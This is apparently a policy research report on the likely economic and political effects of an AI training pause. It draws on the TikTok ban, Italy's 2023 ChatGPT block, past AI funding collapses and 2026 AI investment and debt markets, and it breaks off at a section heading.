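TikTok is a video app that 37% of American adults used in 2025. Many members of Congress wanted to ban it because its owner, ByteDance, is Chinese and might have to give Americans' data to the Chinese government. In April 2024 President Biden signed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it. Pew Research Center asked Americans the same question four times over two years: "Would you support or oppose the U.S. government banning TikTok?" The figures here come from its *8 facts about Americans and TikTok* (2026) and its earlier reports on each survey.

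| Survey | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Support, TikTok users | Support, non-users | Support, Republicans | Support, Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | 22% | 28% | 19% | 60% | 60% | 43% |
| September–October 2023 | 38% | 27% | 35% | 16% | 47% | 50% | 29% |
| July–August 2024 | 32% | 28% | 39% | 10% | 42% | 42% | 24% |
| February–March 2025 | 34% | 32% | 33% | 12% | 45% | 39% | 30% |

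TikTok is the best available example of public support for a technology ban declining. If support for an AI pause fell as far, it would drop from the 67% that Verasight recorded in 2025 to about half. The reasons people changed their minds about TikTok therefore matter a great deal.

The fall in support for a TikTok ban doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that people realized they might lose something they liked. Two-thirds of the fall to the 2024 low came in the first six months, before Congress had passed anything. People who didn't use the app accounted for most of it, while users' views hardly moved. Pew Research Center's *A declining share of adults, and few teens* (2023) reports that support fell from 71% to 49% among people aged 65 and over, few of whom use TikTok. In the summer of 2024, half of all adults thought a ban was unlikely, according to Pew's *Support for a U.S. TikTok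 ban continues to decline* (2024).

Growth in TikTok's user base explains very little of the drop in support for a ban. The share of adults on the app rose from 33% in 2023 to 37% in 2025. Since users were 41 points less likely than non-users to support a ban at the start, the extra users would have lowered overall support by less than two points.

Trump's change of position is another possible explanation for the fall in support for a TikTok ban. He had tried to ban the app as president in 2020 but came out against a ban in March 2024, and many Republicans may have followed him. Republicans' support fell from 50% to 42% between the surveys before and after his reversal. But it had already fallen by ten points in 2023, before he changed his position, and Democrats' support had fallen by 14. After Trump rescued the app in January 2025, Democrats' support for a ban rose somewhat. So party loyalty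 probably explains some of the later movement but not the original drop.

The most convincing explanation is that Pew ran its first survey when public alarm was at its height. The survey took place from March 20 to 26, 2023, and TikTok's chief executive faced a hostile congressional hearing on March 23. As news coverage faded, many people who had never thought hard about TikTok became unsure. Between the first survey and the summer of 2024, the undecided share grew by 11 points and opposition by only six. The share of adults who saw TikTok as a national security threat also fell, from 59% in May 2023 to 49% in early 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025).

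The wording of the question affected the level of support, though not the trend. In April 2024, ABC News asked about a ban that would apply only if ByteDance refused to sell TikTok, and more people supported it than opposed it. In January 2025, 44% of registered voters favored the ban and 37% opposed it, according to Napolitan News Service's *Just 34% Know TikTok ban is Coming* (2025). Only 34% of voters knew that the ban was about to take effect, and even among daily users only 49% knew.

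TikTok went offline late on Saturday, January 18, the day after the Supreme Court upheld the law. *The fall and rise of TikTok (traffic)* (Tomé, 2025) shows that requests from the US to TikTok's web addresses fell by as much as 85%. On the day of the shutdown, traffic to alternatives was almost four times its level a week earlier. Most of the growth came from RedNote, so a law meant to keep Americans' data away from China briefly pushed some of them to another Chinese app.

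The blackout lasted about 14 hours. On Sunday morning Trump, who was to take office the next day, promised to pause the law and protect the companies that kept TikTok running. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected that Trump had no authority to do so, as Allyn and Kim (2025) report in *TikTok is back online in the U.S.* The app returned anyway, and Trump then ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He later extended the delay several times.

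Pew's next survey, about five weeks after the blackout, is the only one of the four that could have captured a reaction to losing the app. Support for a ban was two points higher than before, too small a change to mean much. Opposition rose four points because fewer people were undecided. The blackout was only a mild test of public reaction because it lasted less than a day.

In 2025, 74% of people who opposed a TikTok ban named free speech as a major reason, compared with 63% who named the information and entertainment they got from TikTok and 48% who named people who earn a living on it. Opponents who didn't use TikTok were just as likely as users to cite free speech. People who would lose nothing from a halt can still resent it if they see it as an abuse of power. An AI pause could provoke the same objection if the government seemed to be deciding what people may know or say.

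The law achieved much of its purpose, a year late. In January 2026 ByteDance handed its American operations to a new joint venture, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX together own 45% of it. ByteDance kept 19.9%, according to Schulze's *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026). Congress had passed the law with large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld it unanimously, yet the president was able to leave it unenforced for a year. A president could do the same with a law that pauses AI, especially if ending the pause would be popular.

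### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

Only one of the four halts involved AI. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The order was unrelated to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which had become widely known the day before. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models, did not tell them about it, and did not check whether users were old enough. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT throughout Italy.

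Italians who wanted ChatGPT soon found ways to get it. One developer launched PizzaGPT, a copy that sent people's questions to OpenAI's technology. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italy with other countries and found that Google searches for tools to get around internet blocks rose significantly, as did the use of Tor, software that hides a user's location.

They also tried to measure how the block affected programmers, using public records of work on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Their first paper, from April 2023, compared more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The authors concluded that people had found ways around the block but had lost time doing so.

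A later paper by the same economists makes that result look less certain. They studied more than 36,000 users, measured the quality of their code, and found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. The early figure of a half covered only two days, and the larger study is a better guide. Neither is strong evidence about a halt today, because ChatGPT was only four months old at the time and few people had built their working habits around it.

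Politicians complained too, including Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, who called the authority's decision disproportionate. But nobody had to overrule the authority, because it quickly set conditions for lifting the block. About two weeks in, it gave OpenAI until the end of April to explain how the company used people's data, let them object to that use, and ask users to confirm their age. OpenAI had longer to introduce a proper system for checking ages. It made most of the changes and brought ChatGPT back on April 28.

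Italy's regulator, a small agency, obtained changes from OpenAI in four weeks, mostly because it asked for things the company knew how to do. If it had demanded proof that ChatGPT would never make false statements about people, the service might have stayed offline for years. Other European regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT within two weeks of the original Italian order. In December 2024, Italy's regulator fined OpenAI 15 million euros. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

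### Why a pause in training would feel different

Users of TikTok and ChatGPT lost access to something they had been using the day before, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. A pause in training would let users keep the models they already had.

The drilling moratorium is the closest match to an AI pause, because it stopped new wells and left the old ones producing. Consumers had little reason to care, and the anger came from the industry and the state where it was based. Opposition to an AI pause would probably begin the same way, led by AI companies, their suppliers and the politicians who represent them. Landrieu's success in holding up a nomination shows that one senator can obstruct the government even when most of the country is indifferent.

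However, oil from an old well is as good as oil from a new one, whereas older AI models are worse than newer ones. People used to better models every few months would gradually notice that theirs had stopped improving. They would notice much sooner if a country outside the pause released a better one. TikTok's users moved to RedNote within days, and switching to a foreign chatbot would be just as easy unless the government blocked it. If the government did block it, people would feel the training pause directly.

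## Why AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and late 1980s

A pause could also drive away the people who pay for AI. Those who fear this often cite the AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s, but neither followed a pause. Funders cut AI research mainly because they had decided it was not working, although some funding in the 1970s ended for political reasons that had little to do with AI.

### Machine translation, 1966

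Machine translation was the first branch of AI to lose most of its funding. From the mid-1950s, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid American researchers to translate languages by computer. The agencies mostly wanted translations from Russian, so officials and scientists could read Soviet research. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee, ALPAC, to advise the three agencies on this work.

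In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC considered two reasons for supporting the research. It might be intellectually important, or it might soon save money or meet a practical need. ALPAC concluded that the agencies had mostly wanted practical results, and it judged the research by that standard.

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, reviews the committee's evidence on machine translation. The government had no shortage of translators. One federal service had 4,000 under contract and needed only about 300 in an average month. People took roughly twice as long to read raw computer output as a good human translation, so the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Staff could correct the output by hand, but machine-translated documents then took 109 days at one Air Force division, compared with 65 days from outside contractors. The committee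 saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

ALPAC put the government's spending at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received closer to $12 million or $13 million, because much of the rest probably paid for computer equipment. After the report, substantial US government funding stopped for about two decades. A few projects survived for a while, including one at Wayne State University until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975. Others had ended before the report, including Georgetown University's, which ALPAC singled out for criticism but which had received no funding since 1963. The report therefore sped up a decline in funding that had already begun.

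Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor but criticizes the committee for considering only the US government's need to read Russian. Researchers in Europe and Japan carried on, and the field revived in the 1980s with new methods, as Hutchins recounts in *Machine Translation*.

Reviewers at the National Academy feared that ALPAC's verdict on machine translation would lead agencies to also stop funding computational linguistics, the broader use of computers to study language. They asked the committee's chairman, John Pierce, to say how much support that field needed, and he proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year. That was more than machine translation had received in an average year, even by ALPAC's own count. A government that paused training frontier models might need to give investors a similar assurance about the rest of AI.

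### Congress and military research, 1969

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (called ARPA until 1972), paid for most American AI research from the 1960s. At first it gave large sums to a few well-connected laboratories and asked for few specific results. One large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, according to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*.

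This arrangement became harder to defend during the Vietnam War, when many Americans thought the military had too much influence over universities. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". DARPA's managers had to explain how AI would help the armed forces.

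The amendment did less immediate damage to AI than its wording suggests. DARPA's funding for AI at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, though the agency wanted more progress reports and more tangible results. At Stanford, the amendment had no significant effect on the kind of work the Pentagon sponsored, according to *Department of Defense R&D in the University*. Most of the contracts active there in February 1971 predated the amendment and already met its requirement.

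Other university scientists lost far more. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) find in *Retreating from Science* that the Defense Department's funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered, which they attribute to political pressure. Critics of the Pentagon's role in universities had no particular complaint about AI, so these cuts were unrelated to whether the research worked.

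### James Lighthill's report, 1973

The Science Research Council was the main funder of university science in Britain. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, approached James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, about a survey of AI. Lighthill had no background in the field. He spent 39 working days on the survey and completed it in 1972. The council published it the following year, with comments from four other academics, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

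Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories, which he labeled A, B and C:

- A was advanced automation, such as machinery for factories.
- B was the "bridge" between the other two, and included building robots. Most people would simply have called it AI.
- C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system.

According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill thought factory automation had produced tangible gains and that computers had also helped psychology and neurology. He was far more dismissive of research that treated machine intelligence as a subject of its own. He wanted automation and brain research to continue separately, without this research as a bridge between them.

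One of Lighthill's technical objections was the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches for a solution step by step has several options at each step, so the number of possible paths multiplies as the problem gets longer. With ten options at each step, there are a million paths of six steps and a trillion of twelve. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Programs that solved toy problems could therefore fail on real ones, however much the hardware improved. Lighthill praised one bridge project, Terry Winograd's program, which could discuss a small world of toy blocks in English, but he warned that "One swallow does not make a summer".

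Historians have since questioned how independent the report was. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council gave him a preliminary steer. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticisms to his lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. On this reading, Lighthill, who was new to AI, would have been skeptical of any field whose researchers set out to study something in general and promised uses later.

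There is more disagreement about why the council commissioned the report. John McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* says the council wanted help deciding on requests for money. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council wanted to justify withdrawing funds from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important center for AI in Britain. The two accounts are compatible, since Michie's laboratory was making some of the largest requests.

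Michie gave his own account in *Lighthill 17 years on* (Michie, 1990). The council had already commissioned a review from its own computing committee, which in June 1972 recommended more support for machine intelligence. Flowers separately asked for Lighthill's report, which displaced the official review. Michie's robot project, Freddy, lost its funding in February 1973, two months before Lighthill's argument became public. Michie recalled a "mass exodus" of British researchers, in which the most gifted were the most likely to leave because they could most easily find jobs abroad.

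Michie was not a neutral witness, and he didn't say how many researchers left or how much funding was lost. Several research groups in Edinburgh and Sussex continued. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill claimed that his report had "greatly helped" AI at Edinburgh to flourish, partly by moving Michie to the sidelines, but he was defending a change he had recommended himself. British AI clearly lost its leading robotics project and many researchers, and the damage was concentrated in the kind of work Lighthill had attacked.

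### DARPA gives up on speech

Lighthill's report also raised doubts in Washington. The Defense Department set up a panel, which included some of the leading American AI researchers, that asked several of the same questions. George Heilmeier, who later ran DARPA, drew on the panel's findings. The agency moved money from robotics to projects with a direct military use. The cuts to robotics hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular.

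DARPA also ended its speech program, after a dispute over whether it had succeeded. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, the head of the agency's computing office, committed $3 million a year for five years to build a system that could understand continuous speech. He planned another five years of work after that. He wanted a system that anyone could talk to, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers recommended 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject.

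Carnegie Mellon's program, Harpy, came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had agreed in advance exactly how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers believed the researchers had failed. The agency canceled the second five years. A pause that lasts until companies prove their models safe could end in the same kind of argument unless officials and companies agree on the test first.

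Speech research continued after the program ended. IBM kept working on it, and two former Carnegie Mellon students founded Dragon Systems in 1982 to sell speech recognition using methods they had developed at the university. DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984 and was still paying for it in the late 1990s. This time, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand and held them every year. Speech researchers kept their support through the second AI winter, when others lost theirs, probably in part because the regular tests gave them results to show for the money.

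### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh argues that the AI winter of the 1970s never happened, at least as a collapse of the whole field. His evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so AI was becoming more popular among computer scientists during the supposed winter.

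Other measures also show the field growing during the 1970s. About ten people attended its founding workshop in 1956, and nearly 1,000 registered for its international conference in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s. In 1979 American researchers founded their own association for AI because they had outgrown SIGART.

Haigh thinks the belief in a first winter comes from memoirs and speeches by people at the few laboratories that had depended on DARPA. They lost generous contracts with few conditions, and later wrote the field's history. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many other universities.

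SIGART's membership measures interest better than it measures funding, since joining cost little, many members worked mainly in other fields, and professors could keep paying dues after their university lost its grant. Still, a true AI winter would have reduced confidence as well as funding, and confidence evidently held up. At most, Britain had an AI winter in the 1970s and American AI lost part of its funding. Predictions that a pause would cause an AI winter should therefore rest mainly on the collapse of the late 1980s, which Haigh accepts was real.

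### Japan brings the money back

Government interest in AI revived in Britain and the US when Japan became a rival. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. British and US officials feared that Japan would take over the computer industry.

In Britain, Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed AI research for the council in October 1982 and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had basically agreed with Lighthill in a comment published in 1973. In 1983 the government started the Alvey program, a partnership with industry worth about £350 million over five years. Only part of the money was for AI, but it was still a reversal from a decade earlier, when the government's advisers had turned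 against the field.

Lighthill's verdict kept some influence. Michie wrote that the officials running Alvey were so sensitive about it that they avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and called the subject "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". Areas that fit the new name did well, but machine learning, on which most of today's AI depends, was harder to fit under it. If a pause damaged AI's reputation with funders, support could return just as unevenly, and the research that suffered most might prove to be the most important.

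In the US, DARPA announced the Strategic Computing program in 1983 and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. The agency wanted an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. About 60% of the money was for industry. The program also encouraged private investors, and venture capitalists invested heavily in companies that sold AI.

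### The warning of 1984

Some AI researchers thought this boom would end badly. At the 1984 meeting of the new American association, Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case, though he did not think it was very likely. The Army's vehicles would fail to drive, Japan would give up on the Fifth Generation, every start-up would go bankrupt, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people already called this condition the "AI Winter", a play on "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would block out the sun. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces the discussion.

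Later accounts, including Wikipedia's *AI winter*, credit the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, two leading researchers who had lived through the cuts of the 1970s. Schank, also of Yale, was on the panel, but Minsky was not. Schank gave the clearest explanation of how a collapse would happen. He thought the danger came from large companies, and that newspapers and the public were irrelevant. Companies such as Xerox, Texas Instruments and Exxon had set up AI groups even though there were too few trained people to staff them, and some of the recruits had learned the subject from a book. Schank predicted that when the groups disappointed their employers, company presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense, and the government would lose faith too.

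Other panelists were less worried. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built one of the best-known commercial AI systems, doubted that disappointed customers would abandon a technology that was still useful to them. He thought they would just become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many companies to fail before long but thought government funding would hold up. An audience member then asked for examples, other than McDermott's own, of AI systems that businesses had used successfully in the past five years. McDermott named several but admitted he did not know how much most of them were used.

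### Why expert systems were costly to maintain

Most of the AI that companies bought in the 1980s consisted of expert systems. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules, which a separate program applies to each new case. Researchers at Stanford built an early one, Mycin, to help doctors diagnose blood infections. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used one called XCON to work out which components each customer's order needed. Companies also hoped expert systems would preserve the skills of employees who were about to retire.

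The first difficulty was getting the rules out of the expert. Engineers usually did this through interviews, but people often can't explain their own skills. Michie gives the example of a skilled typist, who can type the alphabet in a few seconds but needs several minutes to write the letters on a blank diagram of the keyboard, and still makes mistakes. Rules from interviews therefore left out much of the expert's skill. Someone had to find the gaps, often after the system was in use, and write more rules to fill them.

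Each new product, drug or regulation could make some of an expert system's rules wrong, and the system could not detect this. Digital's engineers had to change about half of XCON's rules every year. Changing a rule was also risky, because one rule's conclusion could trigger another, so a small correction could cause a mistake elsewhere. Larger systems needed more checking. Companies that had expected to buy a machine version of an expert found they needed permanent staff to maintain it.

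McCarthy called such programs "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make them obsolete or too narrow to use. In 1985 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called these programs the first real commercial products of 25 years of AI research, but thought fixing their weaknesses would take fundamental breakthroughs.

Some companies did make money from expert systems. Michie describes a German firm, Brainware, that built one with more than 30,000 rules for Siemens. Brainware's software derived the rules from records of experts' past decisions, so nobody had to write them all down from interviews. Michie had helped develop this approach and was keen to promote it, but he was probably right that it avoided much of the trouble. By the late 1990s, companies were using more than 12,000 expert systems, often under less ambitious names.

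### The collapse of the late 1980s

The companies that sold special computers for AI were among the first to fail. AI researchers preferred to program in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on the ordinary computers of the early 1980s, so several companies built expensive machines designed to run it. By 1987, general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others could do much of the same work for less, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. One of the main makers, Lisp Machines Inc., went bankrupt that year. Its larger rival, Symbolics, lasted until 1993.

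By the end of 1993, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been taken over. Attendance at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence peaked at more than 5,000 in the mid-1980s, then fell by more than half. Many of those who stopped coming were probably salespeople, investors and customers, so the number of researchers may have fallen less.

Government budgets held up longer. The National Academies give federal spending on AI research with and without Strategic Computing, and the difference is that program's spending on AI research. Figures are in millions of dollars.

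| Year | All federal AI research | Of which Strategic Computing | DARPA's basic AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 106 | 49 | 22 |
| 1985 | 157 | 63 | 34 |
| 1986 | 252 | 116 | 41 |
| 1987 | 257 | 92 | 44 |
| 1988 | 274 | 115 | 36 |

Total federal spending on AI was still rising in 1988, a year after the Lisp machine market collapsed, though there were smaller early signs of trouble. Strategic Computing's spending on AI fell by about a fifth in 1987 and then recovered, and DARPA's spending on basic research fell by nearly a fifth in 1988. Ohlander had predicted that companies would fail while the government kept funding AI, and at least at first he was right.

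DARPA's leaders lost their enthusiasm soon afterwards. Jack Schwartz ran the agency's computing office from November 1987 to September 1989 (Roland and Shiman 2002, *Strategic Computing*). He thought DARPA should back technologies that were about to take off, and he did not believe AI was one of them. In 1988 the Strategic Computing program canceled new spending on AI. Researchers with existing contracts could carry on for a while, which may be why that year's total does not show the cut. Over the next few years DARPA shifted its attention to faster computers, and the program faded away without a formal end.

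Roland and Shiman found that even veterans of the program disagreed about its goals and achievements. DARPA had commissioned the two historians' account, but a later head of the computing office withdrew the funding. He expected that people would dismiss a favorable account as a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use an unfavorable one against the agency.

Japan's Fifth Generation project ended more quietly. The ministry spent roughly $400 million on it and let it run its ten years, but the researchers did not reach their most ambitious goals. Like the makers of Lisp machines, they had designed special computers for AI while ordinary ones kept getting faster. The Japanese government started another ten-year program in advanced computing in 1992, although McDermott had imagined it might give up on the field.

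McDermott's worst case therefore came partly true. Most of the start-ups failed and many researchers avoided the words "artificial intelligence", but government support shrank without disappearing. The field may even have benefited, because according to Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, the loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ideas and AI became more varied.

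### Does the reason for a halt matter?

Both collapses followed a judgment that AI did not work well enough. ALPAC's members thought computer translation was slower and more expensive than human translation. Lighthill thought machine intelligence had produced little of value, and businesses in the 1980s found that expert systems were more trouble than they had expected. A government that paused AI for safety would act on nearly the opposite judgment, that AI was already too capable or soon would be.

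This difference should make an AI winter less likely. Investors who stopped believing in expert systems had no reason to wait for them to improve, but investors who heard that AI was too powerful to release might well want to own a stake in it when the pause ended. Many rig owners kept their crews through the 2010 drilling moratorium for a similar reason. AI companies also have far more customers than the laboratories of the 1970s, which depended on a few government agencies and had almost nothing to sell.

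But funders can withdraw whatever the reason for a halt, and a field can suffer lasting damage even if nobody has concluded that it failed. The Pentagon's retreat from the universities is the best evidence, because Congress had not decided that the research was bad. Gross and colleagues find that universities ended up with fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists who had defense funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. The US lost some of its lead in the fields the Pentagon had supported. The comparison with a pause is imperfect, because Congress restricted the money itself, while a pause would restrict what companies could do with it.

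In 1987, Lisp machines still worked, and so did many of the programs written for them, but the companies that made them could no longer sell enough to cover their costs. A pause could put an AI company that had borrowed heavily during the present investment boom in the same position, even if everyone agreed that its models were extraordinary, because it would still have to repay its creditors on time.

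If a pause lasted for years and nothing terrible happened, investors might also begin to suspect that AI's dangers and abilities had both been exaggerated. The models on sale would have stopped improving, so investors would see little new evidence to the contrary. A pause prompted by fear of AI's power could then end in the same kind of disappointment as the earlier collapses.

Fear of a rival might bring funding back sooner. In the 1980s, the British and American governments resumed funding AI after Japan announced its Fifth Generation computer project, before anyone had solved the problems that Lighthill described. If one country paused AI development while another continued, investors and officials in the country that paused would probably stay interested in AI.

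## What a pause would do to AI investment now

AI now involves far more money than before the funding collapse of the late 1980s, when US government spending on AI research never reached $300 million a year. Capital expenditure by five companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will probably total nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, according to Ma's *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance could* (2026).

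Technology companies used to pay for most of this out of profits, but they have begun to borrow heavily. They borrowed about $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from almost nothing in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). One financial adviser estimated that AI accounted for a quarter of all corporate bond issuance, up from 4% two years earlier. By the end of September, the five big spenders and SpaceX had issued about $254 billion of bonds, according to 高's *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*, which covers research by the bank Morgan Stanley. That is about a third of what the five plan to spend this year, though some of the borrowed money will go to other things.

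AI developers have also promised to buy computing power years in advance. A draft of Anthropic's share-sale documents put its commitments at more than $500 billion, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*. In November, Fortune reported that the company's securities filing listed about $895 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic would still owe this money during a pause unless its contracts let it withdraw.

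Parekh's *AI* (2026) puts AI investment at 3.6% of US GDP at its peak, compared with 2.2% for the railroads and 1.1% for the internet and telecommunications. GDP growth depends on how much investment rises each year, not on its level. If the five companies spent $800 billion again in 2027 instead of $1 trillion, the US would lose about $200 billion of expected new spending, a little over half a percent of GDP. The loss to GDP would be smaller, because some of the money pays for imported equipment and foreign data centers.

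Households are exposed mainly through the stock market. Many people who never chose to invest in AI own some of it through a retirement fund. Optimism about AI was the main reason share prices rose in the year to September 2026, despite a war with Iran and expensive energy, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026).

### The first trading day after the call

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on Saturday, September 12, and chip stocks fell on the next trading day, Monday, September 14. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks these stocks, closed down 5.86%, according to 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026). Nvidia fell 3.3% and its rival AMD 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

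Shares in several of the chipmakers' biggest customers rose. Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) reports that by late morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, though Amazon was down 1.6%. The gains at Alphabet and Meta probably lasted, because the sector that includes them closed up 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost only 0.48%.

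Gil Luria, who runs technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, attributed the split to hyperscalers' ability to cut data center spending, which Nvidia depends on for revenue. Hyperscalers keep building because they expect AI to keep improving and demand to keep growing. If progress slowed, they could stop building and collect the returns on the data centers they already own. Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell, which would leave them with more cash. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and made fuller use of the ones it had.

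Dan Ives, another technology analyst, doubted that spending would fall at all. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. He also pointed out that China was not slowing down, and one of its leading AI companies, Z.AI, had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

Ives's argument is stronger if only one or two companies slow down, and Luria's is stronger if every company has to. Luria doubted that a real slowdown had begun, because no company had announced a halt to training. A pause required by US law would stop Meta from catching up with OpenAI, but it would not stop the Chinese competition that Ives described.

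Later events gave Luria some support. On October 29, Alphabet's shares fell about 12%, their worst day on record, after the company reported that its cash flow had become more negative and said it would keep its spending plans. Investors who react like that might welcome a law that made Alphabet and its rivals spend less.

Other news affected the market on September 14. The price of oil climbed above $108 a barrel in the morning and settled at $105.68. The yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds, which influences the cost of most other borrowing, touched 5%. Traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. These worries could easily account for the small fall in the S&P 500. The index lost another 0.52% the next day, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributed to the expected rate rise. The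 best evidence that the call moved prices is that chipmakers fell so far while some of their biggest customers rose, which worries about oil and interest rates don't explain.

It didn't move them for long. The table uses figures from 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* and *费城半导体指数日内跌2%* (both 2026) and EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). The first two levels are estimates based on the size of the fall.

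| Date in 2026 | Philadelphia Semiconductor Index |
|---|---|
| September 11, last close before the call | about 11,820 |
| September 14, close | about 11,130 |
| September 23, during trading | 12,433 |
| October 6, close | 13,218 |
| October 16, close | 11,137 |

Within a week and a half, chip shares were about 5% above their level before the call. Large falls had also been common that summer, with the index dropping at least 6% during trading on both July 7 and August 18. In October it lost 15.7% in eight trading days, more than twice the September fall. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026) links the October fall to the cost of financing AI rather than to talk of a slowdown.

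We can't work out from the September fall how much a real pause would cost, because investors were reacting only to a change in its likelihood, and nobody knows how large that change was. If the call caused the whole 6% fall by making a pause ten percentage points more likely, investors expected an actual pause to wipe out 60% of the value of chip shares. If it made a pause fifty points more likely, they expected a loss of only 12%.

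### Lenders had already become cautious

Credit for AI was getting scarcer well before the call. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026, the peak for the year, and only about $23 billion in September. According to 吳's *AI債務市場急凍* (2026), September's total was less than half of August's, and no company sold investment-grade AI bonds in the US that month.

Most of the drop probably happened in July. Companies had issued nearly $236 billion of AI debt by the end of May, according to Minevich's *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on Morgan Stanley's research. The bank's total for the first nine months was $466 billion. Subtracting the $236 billion and the figures for June and September leaves about $94 billion for July and August, or about $47 billion a month. If the bank counted debt the same way throughout,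 issuance fell by more than half two months before Amodei's essay.

Morgan Stanley gave three reasons for the weak September: companies had done much of their borrowing early in the year, interest rates had jumped, and new data centers faced political resistance and shortages of permits and power. So the local moratoriums may have made lenders more cautious, even though few of them stopped a project. The bank described the drop as temporary. Its later forecast of nearly $570 billion for 2026 implies about $35 billion a month from October to December, which is more than in September but less than a third of June's total.

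Riskier borrowers were also paying more. Developers had sold four high-yield bonds for data centers since July, and all four sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to the lowest investment grade. In September, banks struggled to resell an $18 billion loan for Oracle's data center project in New Mexico, and traders quoted it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar.

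The call may have made this worse. Ten days later, Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) described buyers as cautious about AI companies' bonds but eager for those of banks and industrial firms. Still, 董 found no major deal had collapsed. Developers were accepting worse terms because they wanted to open their data centers as soon as possible.

### A neocloud's debts

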